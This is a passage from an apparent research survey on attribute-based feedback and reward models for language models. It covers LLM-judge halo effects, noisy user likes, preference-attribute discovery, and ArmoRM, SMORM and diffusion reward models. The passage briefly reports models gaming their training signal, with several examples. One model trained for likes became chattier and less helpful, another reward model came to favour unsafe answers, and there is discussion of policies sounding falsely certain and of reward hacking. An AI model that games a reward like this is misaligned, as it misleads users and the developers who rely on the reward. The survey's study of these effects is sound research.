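Much of the concern about halo effects in models goes back to *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* by Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024). They asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance in one reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts rating the same summaries.

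One likely cause is that a language model writes its scores in sequence, so earlier scores can influence later ones. In a test with GPT-3.5, coherence scores matched expert ratings best when the model gave them first (a rank correlation of 0.400, compared with 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth). The comparison with people is harder to interpret for consistency, because the experts gave nearly all the summaries high marks, and so little variation limits how strongly other scores can correlate with theirs.

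*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in four models that compared chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Asking about each criterion separately changed the scores a good deal but did not change the chatbots' ranking, so scoring all the criteria in one reply does not fully explain the high correlations.

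Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the five scores could predict each judge's overall verdict, using a weighted sum and a more flexible formula. The scores left 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and as much as 90% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. The judges evidently did not derive their verdicts from the scores they reported. A developer who trains a two-stage reward model on such labels may get attribute scores that look like reasons for the verdict but had little to do with it.

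Good qualities often occur together, so high correlations between attribute scores don't prove a halo effect. A student who organises an argument well usually writes good sentences too, so even a perfect rater's scores for the two would be correlated. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate real correlations from halo effects in a study of 12 models grading student essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

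The method starts with a statistical model of how scores arise:

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

The left-hand side is the log odds that an essay gets score $k$ rather than the next lower one. $\theta_n$ is the quality of essay $n$, $\alpha_j$ is the strictness of judge $j$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of attribute $d$, $\rho_r$ allows for differences between repeated gradings, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching score $k$. These values determine the expected score from each judge for each essay on each attribute. The residual is the difference between the actual score and the expected score.

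Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 points on each of five attributes, but the judge gives 160 on all five. Every residual (the actual score minus the predicted one) is then positive. If the judge is often too generous or too harsh on all the attributes of an essay at once, the residuals for different attributes will be correlated. Sunkavalli calls the average of these correlations residual halo. It is near zero for a judge whose deviations on one attribute are unrelated to those on the others.

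On 977 Portuguese essays, the ordinary correlations between attributes ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the 12 model judges, compared with 0.64 for the human scores, so by that measure the models were not clearly worse than people. The models' residual halo was much lower, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 with an average of 0.26. The registered plan compared this average with a residual halo of 0.15 for trained people who had graded different essays, in English. By that comparison, the models appeared to have a stronger halo effect than people.

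Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models grade the same English essays as the people, on the same attributes, and the result reversed:

| Essay set | Residual halo of the models | Residual halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This second comparison was not part of the registered plan, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. One reason for caution is that the human figures depend heavily on which other raters are included. When the calculation included only people, the same raters had residual halo between 0.00 and 0.26. The difference may arise because 11 models outweigh two people in the estimate of each essay's quality. A person who rates an essay more highly than the models do will then have positive residuals on every attribute, which counts as a halo effect even if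 the person is right.

The figure of 0.979 from 2024 therefore doesn't establish that models in general have a stronger halo effect than people. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for ratings of feedback to students. Several attributes were positively correlated in the human ratings, while most pairs were nearly uncorrelated in the model's. Low correlations aren't necessarily better, since random scores would also be uncorrelated.

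Asking for each attribute separately seems to reduce halo. When Sunkavalli gave six of the cheaper models a separate request for each of the five attributes, median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and residual halo fell for five of the six models. This method takes five requests per essay. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests for its main results in order to reduce halo.

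Even without a halo effect, a model may be reliable on some attributes but not others. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found no model that was acceptably consistent on every criterion. In ratings of dialogues, understandability was the least reliable, while naturalness, coherence and engagingness had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.87. More detailed instructions made the scores less sensitive to prompt wording.

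Correlations also don't measure how strict a judge is. Sunkavalli's 12 models all correlated similarly with the human scores for the Portuguese essays (0.47 to 0.56), yet the average scores of the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points out of 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. Such a shift cancels out if one judge compares two outputs, but a reward model trained by regression on scores from both versions would learn it as a difference in quality. People also differ in strictness, and *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the same family of statistical models to separate raters' strictness from the quality of the summaries they rated.

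### Feedback from deployed products

Products collect far more judgements than annotation projects do, but these are usually a thumbs up or down with no reason given, and they can be noisy. In a random sample from Alibaba's medical system, Xu and colleagues judged 96% of the likes to be reasonable but only 76% of the dislikes. Users may dislike an answer because of their mood or its style, or for no apparent reason. About a quarter of the dislikes would therefore mislead a reward model trained on them without filtering.

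The figure for likes offers limited reassurance, because a patient can reasonably like a clear and kind answer without being able to tell whether the recommended dose is right. Trained raters also find correctness hard to judge. Medical experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs Xu and colleagues gave them, which is similar to the high "unsure" rates for some image attributes.

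People's expectations also distort their ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) assigned people different framings of the AI model they were about to use, and concluded that their ratings depended more on what they expected than on how well the model performed.

Xu and colleagues tried to recover why users liked or disliked answers with a language model. It reads the conversation, lists the answer's strengths and weaknesses under headings such as correctness, relevance and completeness, and then predicts whether the user liked it. Its accuracy was 61%, compared with 48.5% for a model that predicted the verdict directly. It correctly identified 88% of the likes but only 32% of the dislikes, which are the noisier signal. The low score on dislikes is hard to interpret, because a model that ignored unreasonable dislikes would also lose accuracy. The attributes it lists are guesses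 about the user's reasons, and the like or dislike can't confirm them.

Optimising directly for likes can make a model less helpful. Xu and colleagues cite experiments at Meta in which the frequency of likes had a correlation of 0.95 with whether users kept coming back. But when Meta trained a model to maximise the probability of a like, its tone became friendlier while its helpfulness scores fell by as much as 16%. The model also said goodbye up to four times as often, apparently because cheerful farewells earned likes.

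## Which attributes existing preference datasets contain

Developers with thousands of recorded choices can search them for attributes instead of guessing a list or asking raters for reasons. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven public datasets. It distinguishes between measurable preferences, which concern attributes that differ between a dataset's paired responses, and expressed preferences, which concern attributes that predict people's choices. Raters can express a preference about an attribute only if the paired responses differ on it, so how developers generate the responses limits what they can learn from the labels.

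### Why some preferences can't be measured

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain what happens when every available reply is secular. Let $p$ be the amount of practical advice in a reply and $s$ its spirituality, with weights $w_p$ and $w_s$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater chooses reply A over reply B with probability

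$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(w_p(p_A - p_B) + w_s(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Suppose $w_p$ is 1 and A contains one more unit of practical advice than B. If both replies are secular, $s_A - s_B$ is zero and raters choose A 73% of the time, whether $w_s$ is 3 or −3, so even a million such labels couldn't distinguish the two values. If A is spiritual and B is secular, raters choose A 98% of the time when $w_s$ is 3 and 12% of the time when it is −3, so a handful of labels would distinguish them. A reward model trained only on the secular pairs will still score a spiritual reply, but that score comes from its earlier training or from correlated attributes, not from what the raters think about spirituality.

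Real datasets can come close to this extreme. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. People varied widely on two dimensions from research on global values: traditional versus secular, and security ("survival") versus self-expression. The models' answers in English were nearly all secular and self-expressive. When a model generated four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

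Zhang and colleagues then had an AI judge label pairs of responses according to one value at a time, and trained models on the labels. With independently generated responses, the trained models beat the originals on the chosen value only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied responses from a single model, they won about 70–90% of the time. A model can therefore fail to learn even a perfectly consistent preference because the pairs seldom differ on the chosen value. The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would notice the change.

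### How the method finds attributes

Movva and colleagues turn each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The result describes how the two responses differ but isn't human-readable, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if response A has more of some property and negative if B has more. This step doesn't use the raters' choices, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to label it.

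GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs on which the feature is strongly active and describing the difference in plain language, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the feature passes only if the model's answers correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, only about five passed.

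Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

$$P(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the rater chose response A, $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Without $\ell$, the coefficient $\beta_j$ for a feature such as "uses headings and lists" would include the effect of the extra length that tends to come with it. Movva and colleagues convert $\beta_j$ into a change in the predicted win rate at equal length.

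The regression controls for length but not for the other features, so its estimates can still have omitted-variable bias. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, and cautious, noncommittal framing lowers it by 21. Many refusals are also cautious, so the two effects probably overlap and can't be added together.

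### How much the features explain

To test how much information the features hold, Movva and colleagues used them to predict people's choices. They compared these predictions with those of a regression on the full embeddings and a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives ROC-AUC (guessing scores 0.5) on the five datasets they analyse most closely. The last column gives the features' gain over guessing as a share of the reward model's gain.

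| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM (conversations about contested topics) | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment (built by Zhang and colleagues from varied responses) | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
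| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

As in Collins and colleagues' first experiment, the model that learned directly from overall judgements predicted them best. This time the attributes came from the data, so a poor guess by the researchers can't explain the result. About two-thirds of the average gap between the reward model and the 32 features remains when the regression uses the full embeddings. Compressing the embeddings into 32 features therefore loses less accuracy than relying on fixed embeddings and a simple regression, which also don't use the prompt. The gap is largest on HH-RLHF, where the prompt appears to matter more. Letting the regression combine prompt and response on that dataset raised the embeddings' score from 0.647 to 0.674.

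Community Alignment includes raters' written reasons, which the method does not use. On 5,000 pairs, an AI judge found that at least one of the four most active features matched the rater's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The judge was told to ignore direction, so "does not discuss AI" would match a rater who liked the discussion of AI. The result is good evidence that the features identify what raters noticed, but weaker evidence that they capture what raters wanted. Raters' stated reasons can also be wrong.

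More flexible methods predict choices better, but most of their features lack reliable descriptions. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the same kind of autoencoder to the choices of three AI judges. The autoencoder produced 18 features with reliable descriptions and achieved ROC-AUC scores of 0.61 to 0.66 in predicting the choices. Features taken from a network trained to predict the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 had reliable descriptions.

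In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer list of criteria would close the gap. They used 42 tasks, such as predicting which short stories readers upvote or which papers a conference accepts. They pooled criteria from four discovery methods, including an earlier one by Movva and colleagues, and compared them with a model also trained on the texts. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the written criteria generally achieved at least 85% of that model's gain over guessing, although some tasks fell below 75%. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they achieved between 61% and 85%.

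For upvotes on short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised ROC-AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit for any number of criteria was 0.668. The model trained on the stories scored 0.79, or about 0.73 after a correction for irrelevant influences. Spangher and colleagues also tried several kinds of aggregator, which made no difference, and better prompts and judges for scoring the criteria, which helped only a little. They thus tested fixes for all three ways attribute feedback can fail (the list, the measurement and the combination), and none was enough. Two people who read the stories and other texts that the criteria underrated often noticed novelty, a twist or especially clear writing, but had trouble defining these qualities any further. Attribute feedback may therefore have a ceiling in such fields, at least when the attributes have to be put into words for an AI judge.

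### Conflicts between datasets

Raters in most of the datasets like direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. On Community Alignment, writing in prose rather than lists lowers the win rate by 48 points. Most other preferences vary by dataset, and some reverse:

- LMArena's users penalise refusals by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, raters penalise responses that engage with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing by 14 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, the penalty for fulfilling a harmful request is 34 points.
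- Reddit and LMArena users favour informal language, while PRISM's raters dislike it.
- Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the refusal features are not identical. To compare 12 other attributes more fairly, Movva and colleagues had one AI judge label 10,000 pairs from each dataset using the same descriptions. The reversals on informality and jokes come from this test. But the prompts still differ between datasets. Someone who enjoys a joke on Reddit may not want one from a chatbot giving medical advice, so a reversal doesn't prove that the two groups of people have different tastes.

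Such conflicts can be a problem because developers often train one reward model on several datasets. Suppose that refusals win 30% of 1,000 pairs in one dataset and 70% of 1,000 pairs in another. Refusals then win half of the combined pairs, so a model that can't tell the datasets apart learns a weight of zero for refusal, although neither group of raters is indifferent. If the first dataset contributes 3,000 pairs instead, refusals win 40% overall and the weight becomes $\log(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$. The weight therefore depends on how much data comes from each source.

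A larger model may distinguish the datasets by prompt style and learn both preferences. It could then refuse a dangerous request phrased like one from HH-RLHF but comply with the same request phrased like one from LMArena. Movva and colleagues warn about mixing the datasets because of the conflicting features, but they did not train models on mixtures to measure the effect.

### Changing labels and weights

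Once developers know which feature is causing trouble, they can easily find the pairs on which it is most active. On LMArena, the pairs on which the refusal feature is most active contain a justified refusal and an unsafe answer, and users almost always chose the unsafe one. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 such pairs and trained reward models on the relabelled data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points (given as "37%" in the paper). Performance on the rest of the test, which includes mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

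The original reward model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on the safety questions, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. The corrected model still got more than half of the questions wrong. The researchers replaced the users' judgement with their own, so the new labels did not record anyone's preference. The same correction also changed the chatbot ranking computed from LMArena's votes. It moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 rating points and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112.

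Conflicts also exist within a dataset. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, so Movva and colleagues could give each annotator $a$ a separate weight for feature $j$:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

$\beta_j$ is the average weight annotators give to feature $j$, and $\tau_j$ is the standard deviation of that weight across annotators. Annotators differed most on the use of paragraphs instead of lists, which had an average weight of −0.37 and a $\tau_j$ of 0.42. No other feature had a $\tau_j$ above 0.22. Most annotators favour lists, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. A single reward model would consistently favour lists, which is the wrong format for that minority.

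Adjusting only this weight, using up to 16 of an annotator's conversations, improved ROC-AUC on that annotator's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small partly because the feature is active in only 16% of pairs. Fully personalised reward models may predict better, but a developer who adjusts named weights can let users choose their formatting without also giving them answers that match their politics.

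### Written principles and fixed lists

An alternative is to have a language model propose the attributes directly. In constitutional AI, a model judges outputs according to a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the judgements and looks for a list $c$ of at most $n$ principles that would reproduce them:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

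Here $p_o$ are the original choices and $p_M(c)$ are the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows $c$. The algorithm shows a model one pair at a time and asks for principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles, takes one from each group, tests how often each matches the original choices, and keeps the best.

On ordinary preference data, the principles did not make GPT-4o agree with people more often, because it already shared most of their preferences. In a harder test, with all the labels reversed, principles derived from 65 pairs raised GPT-4o's agreement with the labels on new pairs from 27% to 66%. The principles must have carried information that the model would not have supplied by itself. Findeis and colleagues also found a conflict similar to those above. Where it applied, a principle favouring neutrality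 over information picked the preferred response 58% of the time on PRISM but only 41% on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods using the top ten attributes from each on five datasets. When each method's ten attributes for a dataset were tested together, 43 of the 50 features from their own method significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from the other. The principles tended to be broader, and on LMArena they included neither the preference for unsafe answers nor the preference for formatting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, though, each method had eight significant attributes, and in a single regression on all 20, eight principles remained significant but only four features did, so a developer could reasonably use both methods.

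Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, asked GPT-4o for the reasons behind 18,319 Chatbot Arena choices and merged its 4,469 different answers into 21 categories, which cover more than 89% of them. The largest are clarity, thoroughness and accuracy. The 89% figure doesn't measure how well the categories predict choices. "Clarity" applies to 48% of the data, but it is so broad that a developer collecting attribute labels would still have to decide what raters should look for.

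Other researchers fix the list of attributes in advance. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) defines a set of factors and measures how much each one influences people and language models. It finds that models' priorities are closer to people's when the models judge texts than when they write them. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) has an AI annotator compare responses on a curated list of traits. Using the same traits everywhere makes comparisons easy. For example, on the dataset MultiPref, experts favoured verbose answers less strongly than non-experts did, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured them slightly more than either group. But the researchers acknowledge that no such list can be complete. A list fixed in advance would probably have omitted the dislike of sustainability advice that Movva and colleagues' method found in Community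 Alignment.

The refusal score of −0.05 that *Feedback Forensics* reports on Chatbot Arena differs from the 31-point penalty mostly because the two use different units. *Feedback Forensics* multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs that differ on the trait. Movva and colleagues' refusal feature is active in 16% of LMArena pairs, and 0.16 × −0.31 is about −0.05. An attribute that strongly affects preferences in the pairs where it appears can therefore score near zero across the whole dataset.

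### Attributes that predict choices but shouldn't be rewarded

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. On those questions, correctness may outweigh everything else, and text embeddings are unlikely to represent it. Their features therefore provide little information about factuality, even though it may be the attribute developers most want to reward. A fixed list of attributes can at least include factuality. In *Feedback Forensics*, greater factual correctness was the third most favoured trait on Chatbot Arena, although an AI annotator judged which response was more correct.

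All these methods find correlations, and a feature can predict choices without causing them. In Community Alignment, advice about sustainability is associated with a win rate 34 points lower, yet 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these answers because the advice was irrelevant. One person asked for help building a first website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of having a website. Asking a model for answers that reflect diverse values may have produced many such answers. A reward model can learn this pattern whatever its cause, and it might then penalise sustainability advice when a user wants it.

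HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Its responses lose 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question, probably because raters wanted a useful answer. A policy could earn the same reward by sounding certain when it isn't, and this would be hard for people to catch, since assertiveness misled raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiments.

Automatic checks can detect some misleading features. Spangher and colleagues check whether a feature reflects the circumstances of a text, such as the time of day when someone posted it, instead of its quality. In one test, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the unsuccessful ones, and their checks detected the mark as misleading. The preference for unsafe answers on LMArena reflects what users chose after seeing both responses, not an accident of how the data was collected. A developer who doesn't want to reward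 that preference has to overrule the users.

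## Reward models trained on attribute scores

Analysing the attributes of past choices can show what raters responded to, but not whether attribute labels produce a better reward model. To test this, researchers train reward models on different labels and compare how well they predict preferences or choose among new outputs. Most of this work on language models uses ratings from existing datasets.

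### ArmoRM

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that later papers often compare against. They objected to the common practice of converting ratings into preferences before training. If one pair of answers is rated 5 and 1 and another is rated 3 and 2, both pairs become "the first answer is better", and the reward model is never trained on the fact that the first gap was four times as large.

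ArmoRM starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained on overall preferences. Wang and colleagues froze that model and added a linear layer, trained on ratings from eight datasets, to predict scores for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, small network, trained on overall preferences, sets the weights used to combine these scores. It does so from the prompt alone, so the weights vary with the prompt, as they do in the reward model of Laguna and colleagues. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1.

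Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so a sum with no negative weights would have favoured long answers. To prevent this, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score:

$$f_i' = f_i - \lambda_i f_{\text{verb}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the predicted score for attribute $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the value that makes the rank correlation between $f_i'$ and $f_{\text{verb}}$ zero on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with ratings from GPT models. If $w_i(x)$ is the weight of attribute $i$ for prompt $x$, the final reward is

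$$R = \sum_i w_i(x) f_i - \Big(\sum_i w_i(x)\lambda_i\Big) f_{\text{verb}}$$

The correction adds a negative weight on verbosity, which the second network could not have produced. The penalty applies whether or not an answer needed its length, so a recipe with every step written out is penalized as much as a padded one with the same verbosity score. The correction also brings the correlation between reward and verbosity to zero only on UltraFeedback, and the correlation may return in a policy's own outputs.

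On RewardBench, a 2024 test of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the overall-preference model it was built on and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The attributes may not account for all of ArmoRM's gain, because its weights were learned from new preference data, which Zhang and colleagues put at about a million examples.

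The advantage did not carry over to newer tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares many reward models on six scores from five later benchmarks. ArmoRM averages 62.3, two points below FsfairX, the overall-preference model it started from. It beats FsfairX on two of the six scores and trails on four. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, it scores 53.2, compared with 50 for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2, a model of the same size trained on overall preferences, averages 76.9. Some current reward models learn from tens of millions of curated preferences, so the amount and quality of data probably explain much of that lead, but ArmoRM's design has not made up for having less data.

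### Training on preferences and attributes together

ArmoRM's reward depends on an answer only through its attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction in SMORM, a 2025 model that learns from both kinds of label at once. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, $h(x,y)$, and two linear "heads" read the same list. One computes an overall score, $r = w_S^\top h$, and the other computes the attribute scores, $f = W_M^\top h$. Training minimises the sum of the two usual losses:

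$$L = L_{\text{BT}}(w_S^\top h) + L_{\text{reg}}(W_M^\top h)$$

The preference pairs and the rated answers can come from different datasets. Both losses change the language model that produces $h$, so the attribute ratings influence what information $h$ contains. The overall head can use all of that information, whether or not it relates to a listed attribute. A developer can score outputs with the overall head, with the average of the attribute scores, or with the average of those two scores.

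Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about how the heads are related. Let $\bar f$ be the average of the predicted attribute scores. Once both heads fit their data as well as they can, there are constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ such that, for every answer,

$$\bar f(x,y) \ge c\,r(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

An answer with a high enough overall score can't have a very low average attribute score. The main assumption is that answers the overall head favours tend to have higher total attribute scores. This is plausible because people usually prefer answers that are more correct and coherent. A halo effect in the ratings would also help to satisfy the assumption, so it can hold even if the ratings are inaccurate.

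The guarantee is fairly weak. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1. An answer with an overall score of 6 must then average at least 2 on the attributes, and an answer with a score of 4 must average at least 1. The first could average 2 and the second 3, so the answer with the higher overall score would have the lower attribute average. Factuality could also fall while the other attributes kept the average up. And $\varepsilon$ becomes very large if answers hardly differ along some directions of $h$, which is likely when $h$ has thousands of dimensions.

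The proof also treats $h$ as fixed, so it would apply equally to two heads fitted to a representation that neither had influenced. A second theorem, which covers joint training, assumes that one representation is ideal for both tasks. Given enough data, both heads then become more accurate because each dataset adds information about that representation. In practice, giving one task more weight can harm the other. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attribute loss ten times its normal weight, the overall head did slightly worse than an ordinary reward model.

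### Results on unfamiliar prompts

To test SMORM on unfamiliar prompts, Zhang and colleagues took the preferences from Skywork, the attribute ratings from HelpSteer2, and the prompts for the policy from Unified-Feedback. They optimised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model against each reward, with best-of-$n$ sampling (up to $n = 405$) and with reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with a "gold" reward model.

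With SMORM, the gold score rose steadily under both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$. It fell during reinforcement learning with ODIN, which learns separate rewards for quality and length, and under best-of-$n$ with GRM, a reward model that is still trained to generate text as well. With larger reward models, based on Mistral 7B, neither GRM nor the ordinary reward model showed clear signs of reward hacking, but SMORM still did better.

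Combining two separately trained models worked less well. When Zhang and colleagues trained a preference model and an attribute model independently and merged their scores, the gold score rose during reinforcement learning, but best-of-$n$ selection was worse than with the preference model alone. They blame the attribute model, which was trained on little data. An attribute model trained only on HelpSteer2's ratings was indeed weak, scoring 55.8% on RewardBench, where guessing gives about 50%. The aggregation method may also have contributed. SMORM takes a plain average of the five HelpSteer2 attributes, so verbosity counts as much as correctness. If the merged score used the same average, a wordy answer could beat a more accurate one.

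Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on human preferences, again with Gemma. These are the results after training on 400,000 preferences from Unified-Feedback:

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) | MT-Bench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| GRM, without attribute labels | 73.8% | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| SMORM, overall head | 76.0% | 83.2% | 73.4% |

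Attribute ratings evidently help a reward model generalise to new prompts, but other methods can help too. Without attribute labels, GRM achieved nearly two-thirds of SMORM's gain on HHH-Alignment and all of its gain on MT-Bench.

SMORM was also trained on HelpSteer2's answers, unlike the other models. Zhang and colleagues removed that advantage in a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by deriving the preference pairs from UltraFeedback's own ratings. Adding the attribute loss raised accuracy on RewardBench from 52.9% to 56.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 36.7% to 49.6%, about the same as guessing. This is the best-controlled comparison and has the least impressive result, though a stronger base model might have benefited more from the ratings.

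The choice of gold judge also limits what the best-of-$n$ and reinforcement-learning results can show. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model of overall preference, trained on Unified-Feedback. A higher gold score means outputs are closer to what those raters preferred overall, but not necessarily more factual. In a separate check on policies trained with familiar prompts, GPT-4o also judged outputs overall, and preferred SMORM's policy to the one trained on the ordinary reward in 76% of comparisons.

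### Five attributes against nineteen

Raters often disagree about the same answer, and 43% of the HelpSteer2 answers with repeated ratings had helpfulness scores at least 2 points apart on the five-point scale. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* therefore produces a range of plausible scores. It turns random numbers into attribute scores in ten steps, using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It does this 32 times for each answer, and the reward is the average over all attributes and repetitions.

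Wang and colleagues trained one version on five attributes and another on ArmoRM's 19, with similar amounts of data:

| Attributes | Source of ratings | Rated examples | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | UltraFeedback | 240,000 | 54.6 |
| 19 | Half of ArmoRM's mixture of datasets | 284,000 | 63.9 |
| 19 | The whole mixture | 569,000 | 65.6 |

The 9.3-point gap between the first two rows is too large for the extra 44,000 examples to explain, since doubling the mixture added only 1.7 points. But the source of the data changed along with the number of attributes. The five-attribute version was trained on a single dataset with ratings from GPT models, none of them for safety, which is a category in RewardBench 2. The 19-attribute version was trained on several datasets with a wider range of prompts and raters, though each example had ratings for only some of the 19 attributes.

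Zhang and colleagues' results show that the data source can affect scores substantially even when the number of attributes stays at five. Training on HelpSteer2's 20,000 ratings instead of UltraFeedback's 240,000 raised their Gemma attribute model's RewardBench score by 5 points but lowered their Mistral model's by 10. More varied data, rather than more attributes, could therefore account for much of the gap between models trained on 5 and 19 attributes. Researchers could test this by training on the same mixed examples twice, once with all the labels and once with only five of the attributes.

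### Ratings against preferences

Wang and colleagues also trained their diffusion model on 273,000 preference pairs. This version averaged 65.8 over the six newer scores, compared with 65.1 for the version trained on 284,000 rated examples. Because each pair contains two answers, the preference version was trained on nearly twice as many answers, and they came from a different collection. The version trained on ratings had no consistent advantage on the two tests of correctness either, scoring 0.7 points higher on one and 0.3 lower on the other.

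*HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA's 2024 follow-up to HelpSteer2, had already made a closer comparison. It collected direct preferences between pairs of answers that annotators had rated earlier, so that models trained on ratings and models trained on preferences could learn from the same text. The best models of each kind were about equally accurate, and the most accurate of all learned from helpfulness ratings first and preferences second. The result suggests that the format of a label matters little. It is weaker evidence on whether to collect several attributes, because helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is close to an overall rating.

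### Testing a reward with controlled rewrites

Researchers can test which attributes a reward depends on by rewriting an answer to change only one attribute and checking whether the reward changes. A reward model's accuracy does not show this. The same kind of rewriting showed that AI reviewers are sensitive to confident language.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) ran small tests of this kind with a software library for examining reward models. ArmoRM scored the more confident version of an answer higher, while Skywork-Reward, an overall-preference model, scored the less confident one higher. Length made almost no difference to ArmoRM's scores, as its correction is meant to ensure. Each test used only two or three pairs, so these results are only hints.

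Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, use rewrites on a larger scale and then correct the reward. For each attribute on a list that includes length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), they train a small network to find a matching signal inside the reward model. Natural differences between answers tie the signal to the attribute, and rewrites that raise or lower the attribute set the signal's direction. Without the natural differences, the signal's correlation with its attribute fell from 0.55 to 0.17, and without the rewrites, it moved in the right direction 75% of the time instead of 99%.

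The correction changes only the last layer of the reward model, which computes the score as $w^\top h$. If $C$ is the direction in which $h$ tends to move when the attribute increases, the new weights are

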